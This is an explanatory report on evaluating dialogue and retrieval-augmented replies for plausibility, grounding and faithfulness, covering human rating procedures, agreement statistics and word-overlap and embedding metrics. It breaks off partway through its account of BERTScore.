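# Human ratings and automatic scores of grounding, faithfulness and plausibility in dialogue responses

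## What do grounding, faithfulness and plausibility mean for a dialogue response?

Researchers judge a dialogue system's replies by their plausibility, grounding and faithfulness. A plausible reply is a sensible next turn in the conversation. A grounded reply is supported by a particular document, called the source. A faithful reply is supported by the source and also answers the question, though many researchers use "faithful" more loosely. Factuality is a separate property, since a factual reply is true of the world whether or not it agrees with the source.

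The distinctions matter most for systems that answer from documents, such as a help-desk assistant that works from product manuals. The user cannot tell from the wording of a fluent answer whether the manual supports it.

Such a system has a retriever, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and a generator, now usually a large language model, which writes the reply using those passages and the conversation so far. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *MTRAG*, a set of test conversations from IBM Research, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) split their documents into passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave each model the question, the earlier turns, some instructions and, in the full version, five retrieved passages.

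The earlier turns are included because people don't talk in self-contained sentences. In one MTRAG example, a user asks who runs Apple and then types only "its address?", which a language model has to expand into a full question before the retriever can find much that is useful. So a reply has to fit both the passage and the conversation, and it can fail to fit either one.

### The capital of Spain

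In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) collected human judgments of plausibility, grounding and faithfulness on the same replies. They explain grounding and faithfulness with an example in which the conversation is about European countries and the document is about European capitals. The user asks for the capital of Spain, and the system replies "Castellano", a Spanish name for the Spanish language.

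Chiesurin and colleagues call a reply grounded when it, or a paraphrase of it, appears in the document, so this reply is grounded if that word occurs there. It is not faithful, because a faithful reply must also answer the question and follow from the dialogue.

Their raters judged plausibility before they saw the document, so a plausible reply can be wrong. The invented replies below show how the remaining cases differ. For all but the last, suppose the passage's only facts about Spain are that its capital is Madrid and its official language is Castellano.

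| Reply (invented, except "Castellano") | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Castellano." | doubtful | yes | no | no, as an answer |
| "Barcelona." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Madrid, home of the Prado museum." | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Seville.", from a passage that wrongly names Seville as the capital | yes | yes | yes | no |

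"Castellano" gets a "doubtful" because the verdict depends on the rater, and someone who takes it for a town might accept it. The Seville reply is more troubling because it is fully faithful and still misinforms the user.

The Prado reply fails on grounding because most researchers apply the test to the whole reply, so one unsupported detail is enough to fail it. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives an example from a real system. Asked where the band One Direction are from, the model answered London and then added the Irish town of Mullingar. The addition was correct, but the passage did not contain it.

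Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference between support and truth as two rules. Under the support rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not back up. Under the truth rule, it is a hallucination only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or one of its specific claims is false. Under both rules, a correct answer on its own passes, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail fails. The rules differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, as in the Prado case. Valjakka and colleagues were working with short answer keys, where punishing a true extra detail makes little sense. They accept that support is often the right test for systems that answer from documents.

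### What the formula leaves out

Chiesurin and colleagues also define faithfulness formally. Let H be the dialogue history, K the set of statements in the source, and uₙ the reply. Then uₙ is faithful with respect to K and H if and only if there is a non-empty part Γₙ of K such that

Γₙ ⊨ uₙ and E(H, uₙ) ≠ ∅.

The symbol ⊨ stands for semantic consequence, which means that uₙ cannot be false if everything in Γₙ is true. E(H, uₙ) is the reply's explicature, a linguists' term for the full statement that a speaker conveys with a shortened one. It must be non-empty, which means that a reader must be able to tell what the reply means in context.

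Chiesurin and colleagues took the entailment half of their definition from earlier work. They credit it to Adlakha and colleagues (2021), in *TopiOCQA*, the collection of question-and-answer dialogues on which Chiesurin and colleagues ran their tests. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of dialogues in which paid workers rewrote unsupported replies, uses the same entailment condition, without the explicature, as its whole definition of faithfulness.

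The formula doesn't seem to exclude "Castellano" unless it also excludes "Madrid", the right answer. A single noun is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking no set of statements entails either word. To accept short correct answers, one has to read entailment loosely, so that a source "entails" any word it contains, and then "Castellano" passes too. The explicature condition doesn't exclude it either, because in context the reply means "The capital of Spain is Castellano", which is false but easy to interpret.

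Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, from whom Chiesurin and colleagues took the explicature, give it more work to do. They call a sentence Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS, when four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, some parts P of a body of documents.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
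3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time at which it applies.
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, …", with the explicature in place of the dots.

In their running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The passage never states his age, but it gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so a hearer who does the subtraction will affirm the sentence. The number 25 does appear in the passage, but only as the day of the month, so matching words can mislead. AIS therefore lets a hearer draw inferences. Chiesurin and colleagues' prose definition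 of "grounded" seems narrower, because it refers to a reply or paraphrase found in the document.

"Castellano" fails the same test, since no sensible hearer would affirm that, according to the document, the capital of Spain is Castellano. Replacing Γₙ ⊨ uₙ with Γₙ ⊨ E(H, uₙ) would thus make the formula work for one-word replies.

The formula would still be incomplete. Suppose the system had replied, "The official language of Spain is Castellano." That sentence needs no expanding and the source entails it, but it doesn't answer the user's question about the capital. Neither definition requires the response to answer the question. Rashkin and colleagues left relevance out on purpose, to measure attribution separately from other qualities. They also decline to judge truth, which depends on how good the source is. Chiesurin and colleagues' omission looks like a gap between their formula and their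 prose. The prose is the better guide to their results, since it describes what their annotators were judging. Closing the gap would require a further condition, that E(H, uₙ) answers the user's last question, which someone would have to judge case by case.

A reply can be well grounded and still evade the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google test of answers drawn from long documents, gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is that the company faced challenges in the third quarter that affected its revenue. The financial report supports this reply, but the reply gives none of the reasons. A system could get a high grounding score with such replies, so the test disqualifies any reply that does not address the request, however well grounded it is.

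### One property, several names

Researchers mostly agree that whether a response is supported by its source is a separate matter from whether it answers the question, but they use different terms for these two properties.

| Work | Term for backing by the source | Treatment of answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | attributable | left to other measures |
| Dziri and colleagues, *FaithDial* | faithful | separate label, "uncooperative", for replies that fail |
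| *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* | faithful | "correctness" |
| Katsis and colleagues | faithful | "appropriateness" |
| Jacovi and colleagues | grounded | "eligible" |
| Chiesurin and colleagues | grounded | part of "faithful" |

Chiesurin and colleagues define "faithful" more strictly than the others. In *FaithDial*, a reply can be faithful but uncooperative, whereas Chiesurin and colleagues require a faithful reply to be cooperative too. A reader who applies the *FaithDial* definition to their results will assume that every unfaithful reply is unsupported, when some are only irrelevant. From here on, this report uses "faithful" in the stricter sense and "grounded" for what most of the others call faithful or attributable.

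Definitions that share a label also differ in smaller ways. Katsis and colleagues accept support from earlier turns as well as from the passages. The definitions also handle replies such as "I don't know about that" differently. Such replies don't meet the *FaithDial* definition, which requires at least one supporting fact. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) put such replies in a separate class, "generic", on the grounds that admitting ignorance is better than making something up. Jacovi and colleagues accept statements that need no grounding, and rely on their check of whether a response answers the user to catch empty replies.

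The meanings of "factuality" and "hallucination" have shifted the most. Jacovi and colleagues' "factuality" score measures accuracy with respect to the document in the prompt, which is grounding. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for output unconnected to the source text, and that many researchers now use it for any fluent statement that is false. In their example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. A claim that a technique reduces hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless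 the reader knows which definition it uses.

### Grounding between speakers

In the study of conversation, "grounding" has an older and different meaning. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use it for the work two people do to establish that they have understood each other. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask the question until Barbara had checked it and he had confirmed it. The speakers aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

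Repetition is one way to establish grounding. When one speaker reads out the start of a book's identification number, "F six two", and the other says "F six two" back, this is evidence that the second speaker heard it correctly. Chiesurin and colleagues look for the same behavior in dialogue systems. They call it lexical alignment, the repetition of the user's words in the reply.

A reply can do well on one meaning of grounding and badly on the other. In another invented case, the reply "The capital of Spain is Barcelona" repeats nearly all the words of the question, which gives the user good evidence that the system has understood it, but the passage does not support the answer at all. *Is That Clear?* (2026), on assistants that ask clarifying questions, makes the same distinction, saying that conversational grounding secures enough understanding for the purpose at hand but does not make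 what comes next right. Chiesurin and colleagues suspected that users would treat conversational grounding as a sign that a reply is supported by its source, and built their study around that concern.

### Correlation, agreement and overlap

Correlation is one of several statistics used to compare human ratings with automatic scores. It measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no such relation) to 1 (perfectly matched). The rank versions, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, use only the order of the scores, which is convenient when a metric produces decimals on its own scale.

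Precision is the share of the items a method picks out that are right. Recall is the share of all the right items that it picks out. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. When the items are words, precision and recall measure overlap between two texts. Suppose the reference answer, written by a person, is "London, England" and the system replies "One Direction are from London, England". Two of the reply's six words are in the reference, so precision is 1/3. Both reference words are in the reply, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.5, even though nothing is wrong with the reply. The same three measures apply to a detector of ungrounded replies, where precision is the share of flagged replies that are ungrounded.

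Raw agreement can make two raters look more consistent than they are. If each calls 90% of replies grounded and they decide independently, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this chance agreement with the formula (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), so if these raters agree on 90% of replies, their κ is only 0.44. Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α apply the same kind of correction to larger groups of raters.

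A metric's agreement with human raters can be measured over systems or over single replies. System-level agreement means that the metric's scores and the raters' scores, averaged over many replies, put the systems in the same order. Response-level agreement means that the two match on each reply. Averaging can hide many individual mistakes, so a metric may rank systems correctly and still be of little use for catching a particular bad answer. System-level comparisons also tend to rest on very few data points. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* had four models, which can be ranked in only 24 ways, and found that correlations between rankings of the four were not statistically significant. It compared the metrics with human judgments of 1,200 single responses instead.

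## How do people rate these properties, and how reliable are the ratings?

Human ratings depend a good deal on how researchers collect them, although researchers usually treat them as the standard that an automatic metric has to match. Two teams could get quite different percentages for the same set of replies if they asked their questions in a different order or excluded different replies from the count.

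### The order of the questions

In the study by Chiesurin and colleagues, a rater first sees only the conversation and the reply, and decides whether the reply is plausible. If it isn't, the rating stops. Otherwise, the rater gets the document and judges whether it is relevant to the question, whether the reply is grounded, and whether the reply is faithful.

A hired annotator and one of the co-authors rated replies from four sources, each of which answered 500 TopiOCQA questions. The sources were a retriever paired with a model trained on TopiOCQA, GPT-3 (a large language model from OpenAI) with retrieved passages, GPT-3 without them, and people.

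| Replies from | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever with trained model | 97.2% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3 with retrieved passages | 100.0% | 46.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3 alone | 91.6% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| People | 99.8% | 98.6% | 93.0% |

GPT-3 with passages got a perfect score for plausibility even though fewer than half of its replies were grounded, so plausibility ratings are of little use for identifying unsupported replies.

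The order of the questions affects the other two columns. Every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of replies out of 500, and some cannot be shares of the plausible replies alone, so implausible replies seem to count as ungrounded even though nobody compared them with the document. The effect is small here. GPT-3 gave 42 implausible replies, and leaving them out would raise its grounded score from 22.6% to 24.7%.

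Stopping early also makes it harder to find replies like "Castellano", because a rater who thinks that reply is implausible never records that the document contains the word. This may partly explain why so few replies were grounded but unfaithful, at most 33 of the 500 from any source.

Rashkin and colleagues also hide the source at first, but they begin by asking whether the rater can understand all the information in the reply, given the conversation. The rater then sees the source and decides whether it supports everything in the reply. They found it crucial to hide the source during the first step, because raters tend to forgive an unclear reply when the source helps them fill in what is missing.

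Their attribution score leaves out every reply that raters couldn't understand, which can make a poor system look good. They tested a small version of T5, a Google language model, on QReCC, a set of question-and-answer conversations. The model's attribution score was 82.6% before any training on QReCC and 87.9% after. But raters could understand only 43% of its replies before training, against 99% afterward. The share of all replies that were both understandable and attributable rose from about 36% (0.43 × 0.826) to 87%.

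A reply can be understandable without being plausible. One user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system replied that the Beatles, the Kinks and several other bands were at its forefront. Raters marked the reply attributable, although it gives no era, because they had been instructed to ignore relevance. Rashkin and colleagues needed several examples to teach them this, since people tend to judge a reply as a whole.

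Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters to judge plausibility and support separately. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. Raters saw the question and two candidate answers with their quotations, marked whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported, and then chose the better one.

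Raters answer both questions about every reply, so they can record combinations that the stopping rule would hide. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation backed this up, but the answer doesn't explain why, and raters marked it supported but implausible. Under Chiesurin and colleagues' procedure, raters would have stopped before looking at the quotation.

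Menick and colleagues mainly score answers by the share that are both supported and plausible. GopherCite's best score was 80% on 115 short factual questions and 67% on 121 questions that called for an explanation. A joint score can't be higher than the lower of its two parts, and it doesn't show which part failed. On the factual questions, about 90% of the answers were plausible, so most of the failures came from lack of support.

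Ratings depend on the evidence shown to raters as well as on the answer. Menick and colleagues also had raters judge the same human-written reference answers with three different pieces of evidence. With the paragraph that an earlier annotator had picked out as containing the answer, 83.5% passed. With the one sentence in the article that best matched the question and answer, 51.3% passed, and with the article's first sentence, 19.1% passed.

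*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that searches Google before it replies. Raters judged separately whether its replies were "supported" and "plausible", with the search results as evidence. These results are truncated fragments of web pages, so a true and relevant reply could be rated unsupported because the useful sentence was cut off.

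"Supported" in GopherCite's instructions is also stricter than "grounded". The evidence has to convince the rater that the whole answer is true, and a rater who knows that the answer is false should mark it unsupported. The Seville reply from the previous section would fail this test if the rater knew the capital of Spain. Raters didn't always apply the rule, though. On TruthfulQA, a set of adversarial questions, they marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were rated truthful and informative in a separate rating. One answer marked supported said that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and cited the company's slogan as evidence. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true.

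### Opinions and small talk

Much of what people say in conversation has no source. In one exchange from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one crowd worker chats with another who can consult Wikipedia, the first worker says they were born in Kentucky and asks whether the second has ever been there. The second replies that they have been there a few times and that their parents are from Kentucky. The Wikipedia passage gives only Kentucky's location, so a rater has to decide whether the passage ought to support a remark about the worker's parents.

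Rashkin and colleagues' raters marked this reply as not attributable. They judged only 15.6% of the human replies from this dataset attributable, a lower share than for any of the four models tested on it. The share was this low even though the researchers had tried to avoid small talk by choosing replies that followed a question. The researchers point out that the workers who wrote the replies were free to use the documents or not, and often gave their own thoughts. Their definition does not cover questions and commands, because neither is a proposition. They leave open how to rate a reply that is partly information and partly entertainment.

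In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) used a strict rule that counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations if the source did not contain them. They also labelled vague replies "generic" and supported replies that fail the other speaker "uncooperative".

Linguists applied these labels to human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets. In all three, more than 60% of the replies contained information that the source did not support.

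| Dataset | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total | Share of unsupported replies that were personal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 50.9% |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 56.2% |
| Topical-Chat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 61.5% |

Four crowd workers then labeled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and put the total higher, at 74.4%.

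The totals depend heavily on the rule about opinions, as the last column shows. If raters exempted personal disclosure, the totals would fall to roughly 25–30%, assuming those replies had no other fault. That is far below 60%, but still a lot of unsupported factual claims.

Whether disclosure is a fault depends on who is speaking. People can reasonably share personal stories about Kentucky, but a system trained on their conversations may start to mention parents it doesn't have. Dziri and colleagues found that on Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2% of replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, were unsupported, compared with 62.0% of the human replies it was trained on. Most of GPT-2's unsupported replies were disclosure.

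The "uncooperative" label was also important. Dziri and colleagues tested CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added controls that steer it toward the source. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the source supported 61.5% of CTRL's replies and 32.7% of the human ones, so CTRL would score far higher than people if only grounding were rated. But 42% of CTRL's replies were uncooperative, and most of those copied large pieces of the source without regard for the conversation. Only 19.5% of its replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with about 24% for people.

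### One bad sentence in a long reply

A reply is supposed to fail if even one detail is unsupported, but a rater who gives a single verdict on several sentences may pass a text that is mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this tendency in four collections of summaries with one human label per summary. In these labels, "faithful" has the looser sense of supported by the source.

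The collections had no human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models of between 4 and 32 billion parameters to judge each sentence. They combined these judgments by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence fails (the strict rule), or the mean, which is the share of sentences that pass. For a three-sentence summary in which one sentence fails, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. They then correlated both scores with the human labels. Each cell in the table gives the correlation with the minimum first and with the mean second.

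| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

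The human labels followed the mean more closely with all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and with three of the five on the other two collections. Many of the differences are small compared with their margins of error, which range from ±0.06 to ±0.10 outside HaluEval. HaluEval has 20,000 summaries and a margin of only ±0.01, so its result is much more certain.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm sends the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge could be wrong without undermining their conclusion, and had an annotator label 492 sentences to check the judges. Every judge stayed under its limit, but the worst was wrong on 28.6% of the AggreFact-Other sentences, where the limit was 32.2%.

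They also checked some of the human labels. In each collection, an annotator reread up to 25 summaries that people had labeled faithful but all five judges had flagged as having a problem. The annotator confirmed 10 of the 13 flagged sentences as errors in AggreFact-CNN (77%), 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other (79%), 5 of 10 in DiverSumm (50%) and 24 of 27 in HaluEval (89%).

The audit shows that some of the human labels are wrong, but not how many, because the counts are small and come from the summaries most likely to contain mistakes. Such summaries made up 40% of those that people had passed in AggreFact-Other, but only 2% in AggreFact-CNN. Some of the confirmed errors, especially in HaluEval, were boilerplate or navigation text from web pages, which a rater might reasonably have ignored.

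Dialogue replies are often shorter than summaries, and for a single sentence the minimum and the mean are the same. The bias could still arise within a sentence, for example if a rater accepts "Madrid, home of the Prado museum" because the main point is right. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets when they split sentences into separate claims.

In Chiesurin and colleagues' study, about 30% of GPT-3's replies had more than one sentence, compared with 2% of the trained model's. If the raters averaged across the sentences in a reply, GPT-3's true grounding scores would probably be even lower than the reported ones.

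### When nearly every reply passes

Rashkin and colleagues had five trained raters judge each reply and got fairly high agreement on attribution, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.76 on QReCC and 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Agreement was lower (α = 0.54) between the raters and two expert co-authors, who rated 50 of the QReCC examples. Where they differed, the raters were usually more lenient. Most disagreements were over names, for example when a reply gave a person's full name and the passage used only part of it.

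Such figures depend on the mix of replies as well as on the skill of the raters. Suppose two raters judge 100 replies, nearly all of them good:

| | Second rater says "faithful" | Second rater says "not faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| First rater says "faithful" | 90 | 5 |
| First rater says "not faithful" | 5 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 replies, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each labels 95% of the replies "faithful", so chance agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

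Now suppose half the replies are bad. The raters agree that 45 are good and 45 are bad, and they split the other ten as before. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so κ is 0.80.

The κ of −0.05 reflects a real problem with the ratings, not just a quirk of the formula. The two raters never flagged the same reply as bad, so their ratings are no use for finding bad replies. If both had flagged the same five replies and passed the rest, κ would have been 1.

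Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, ran into this problem with a working system that answers questions using the Danish national encyclopedia. Three annotators scored 100 replies from 1 to 5. For what the paper calls faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved sources support the claims, the mean score was 4.78 and α was 0.01. For relevance to the question, the mean was 4.18 and α was 0.50.

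They attribute the low α to the crowding of scores near 5. Crowding does make α fragile, because with so few low scores, a handful of disagreements decides the result. But they are wrong that even perfectly consistent raters would get an α near 0 if almost every reply received the same score. α is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so raters who never disagree get an α of 1, as long as the scores vary at all. An α of 0.01 means that the annotators disagreed about as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their scores among the replies.

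The annotators' scores contain some signal, since their average had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the scores of a language-model judge. One possible reason for the contrast with α is that α counts it as disagreement when one annotator is consistently harsher than another, which may have little effect on the rank correlation. The high mean supports Hussain and Nielbo's conclusion that nearly all the system's replies are grounded, but the annotators' scores are a much weaker guide to which replies are the exceptions.

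The same reasoning applies to Rashkin and colleagues' higher figures. They deliberately chose models of very different quality, including some that never saw the document, so their raters had many clear failures to agree on. The same raters could get a much lower α on a current assistant that rarely makes unsupported claims.

### What researchers report

Some teams screen raters for agreement with the researchers before the main work begins. Menick and colleagues compared candidates' ratings with their own and kept candidates who matched at least 85% of the time, which was 24 of 100 in the first round. This removes careless raters, but it also removes careful raters who disagree with the researchers.

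Many papers omit details of how they collected human ratings. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, six of them on dialogue. They checked each for ten details, including the definition of hallucination, the guidelines, the number of raters and their agreement. Only eight evaluations included all ten. Five did not define hallucination, and six gave raters examples of how to do the task.

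Twenty-seven of the evaluations had no agreement figure. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that some researchers leave out low figures for fear of rejection, and they ask reviewers to accept such figures when researchers have trained and checked their raters properly. They did not measure agreement on their own reading of the papers because it would have taken too much time, but two of them rechecked all the entries.

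Chiesurin and colleagues also give no agreement figure for their ratings of plausibility, grounding and faithfulness. They ran several pilot rounds until their two annotators had resolved every disagreement. This is a sensible way to train raters, but it doesn't show how often the two would have differed on the replies in the main study. The trained model had 81 more grounded replies than GPT-3 with passages, and it could still lead even if a fair number of ratings were randomly wrong. The counts of grounded but unfaithful replies are less certain because none exceeded 33, so a few changed ratings would alter them noticeably.

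## How does an automatic metric score the same response?

An automatic metric scores a reply by comparing it with another text, usually a human-written answer or the source. A metric that compares the reply with the source alone can at best measure grounding, not faithfulness, because checking whether a reply answers the user's question requires the conversation.

| Metric | Compares the reply with | Reads the last question? | Reads earlier turns? |
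|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BLEU, ROUGE | a human-written answer | no | no |
| Knowledge-F1 | the source | no | no |
| K-F1++ | the source | only to delete its words from the reply | no |
| BERTScore | a human-written answer or the source | no | no |
| Entailment models, including the FaithDial critic | the source | no | no |
| Q² | the source | no | no |
| PMI-Faith | the source | yes | yes |
| RAGAS faithfulness | the source | yes, to split the reply into claims | no |
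| LLM judge | whatever its prompt contains | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

Chiesurin and colleagues used the kinds of metrics listed in the first six rows. The next three sections cover how well such scores match human ratings.

### Word overlap with a human answer

Exact match gives a reply 1 if it is identical to a human-written answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1, the word-overlap score from the first section, gives partial credit. The definition in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) simplifies to

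F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the human answer).

If several people answered the question, the highest score counts. The scoring for *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading-comprehension questions, also ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". In one SQuAD example, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match between them is 0, and F1 is 2 × 2/(2 + 4), or 0.67. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses this method for questions asked in conversation, with an extra rule that if at least half of the human answers say the passage can't answer the question, a system gets credit only for abstaining.

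BLEU and ROUGE also take account of word order. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at sequences of one to four words. For each length n, it finds pₙ, the share of the reply's sequences that also occur in the human answer. Each sequence in the answer can be matched only once, since otherwise "Madrid Madrid Madrid" would have perfect one-word precision. The usual formula is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

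where B is a penalty for replies shorter than the human answer. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, because a single short reply often has no matching four-word sequence and gets 0.

ROUGE, a summarization metric, measures recall. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both the response and the human answer, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the length of the human answer.

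Suppose a person has written "Madrid is the capital of Spain." If articles count as words, three possible replies score as follows.

| Reply | F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Spain is Madrid." | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| "The capital of Spain is Barcelona." | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| "Madrid." | 0.29 | 0 | 0.17 |

The Barcelona reply ties with the correct sentence on ROUGE-L and nearly ties on BLEU, because both contain the phrase "the capital of Spain". The one-word answer is also correct but scores lowest on all three metrics.

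One remedy is to use recall alone, as *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* does, so that extra words don't lower the score. But if the human answer is just "Madrid", then "Madrid or Barcelona" gets a perfect recall of 1.

These metrics don't take the conversation as input, but the person who wrote the reference answer had read it, so a close match between the reply and that answer is indirect evidence that the reply answers the question. It is weaker evidence about grounding. F1 lowers a reply's score for any detail missing from the reference answer, even if the source supports that detail.

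### Word overlap with the source

Knowledge-F1, or K-F1, uses the F1 formula to measure word overlap between the reply and the source. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) introduced it for datasets that record which passage the human speaker used. A system that copies this passage word for word scores 100, whatever the user said. The human replies score 35.9 on Wizard of Wikipedia and only 5.2 on CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films. A reply may also score low because the system used a different passage, even one that supports the reply just as well.

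K-F1 gives credit for common words such as "of", and for words that the reply repeats from the question. The same paper addresses the common words with a separate metric, Rare F1, which compares the reply with the human one and counts only infrequent words. Chiesurin and colleagues address the repetition with K-F1++, which deletes from the reply every word that appears in the question, then computes K-F1 on what is left.

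Suppose the source is "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The wrong reply "The capital of Spain is Barcelona" shares five of its six words with the six-word source, so its K-F1 is 2 × 5/(6 + 6), or 0.83. K-F1++ deletes all five shared words because they are also in the question, leaving only "Barcelona", so the score is 0.

The right reply, "Madrid", is a single word that appears in the six-word source, so its K-F1 is 2 × 1/(1 + 6), or 0.29. The word isn't in the question, so K-F1++ is also 0.29. K-F1 therefore scores the wrong reply much higher than the right one, while K-F1++ scores the right one higher. Dropping articles, as SQuAD does, would change the K-F1 scores only slightly, to 0.80 for the wrong reply and 0.33 for the right one.

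The score of 0.29 is still low for a perfect answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* points out that a good answer usually covers only a small part of its source, so a metric shouldn't penalize omissions. The paper proposes K-Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the source, and K-Precision++, which first makes the same deletions as K-F1++.

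| Reply | K-F1 | K-F1++ | K-Precision | K-Precision++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Spain is Barcelona." | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| "Madrid." | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The capital of Spain is Madrid." | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The full correct sentence scores 1.00 on K-F1 but 0.29 on K-F1++, because K-F1++ deletes words from the reply but not from the source. The last reply contradicts the source and still gets a K-F1 of 0.92, because "not" is only one of its seven words.

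Deleting the question's words can also remove the answer. If the user asks "Is the capital of Spain Madrid or Barcelona?" and the system replies "Madrid", K-F1++ has no words left to compare.

None of the four metrics measures whether the reply answers the question. Suppose the source were "Madrid is the capital of Spain, and Castellano is its official language." The replies "Madrid" and "Castellano" would each score 0.15 on K-F1 and K-F1++ and a perfect 1.00 on both versions of K-Precision.

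### Similarity of meaning

Word overlap gives no credit for paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second sentence means nearly the same as the reference.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model such as BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each token is then paired with its most similar token in the other text. For a reply r and a comparison text x,

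P = average, over the tokens in r, of the highest similarity to any token in x,

R = average, over the tokens in x, of the highest similarity to any token in r,

and F1 combines them in the usual way.

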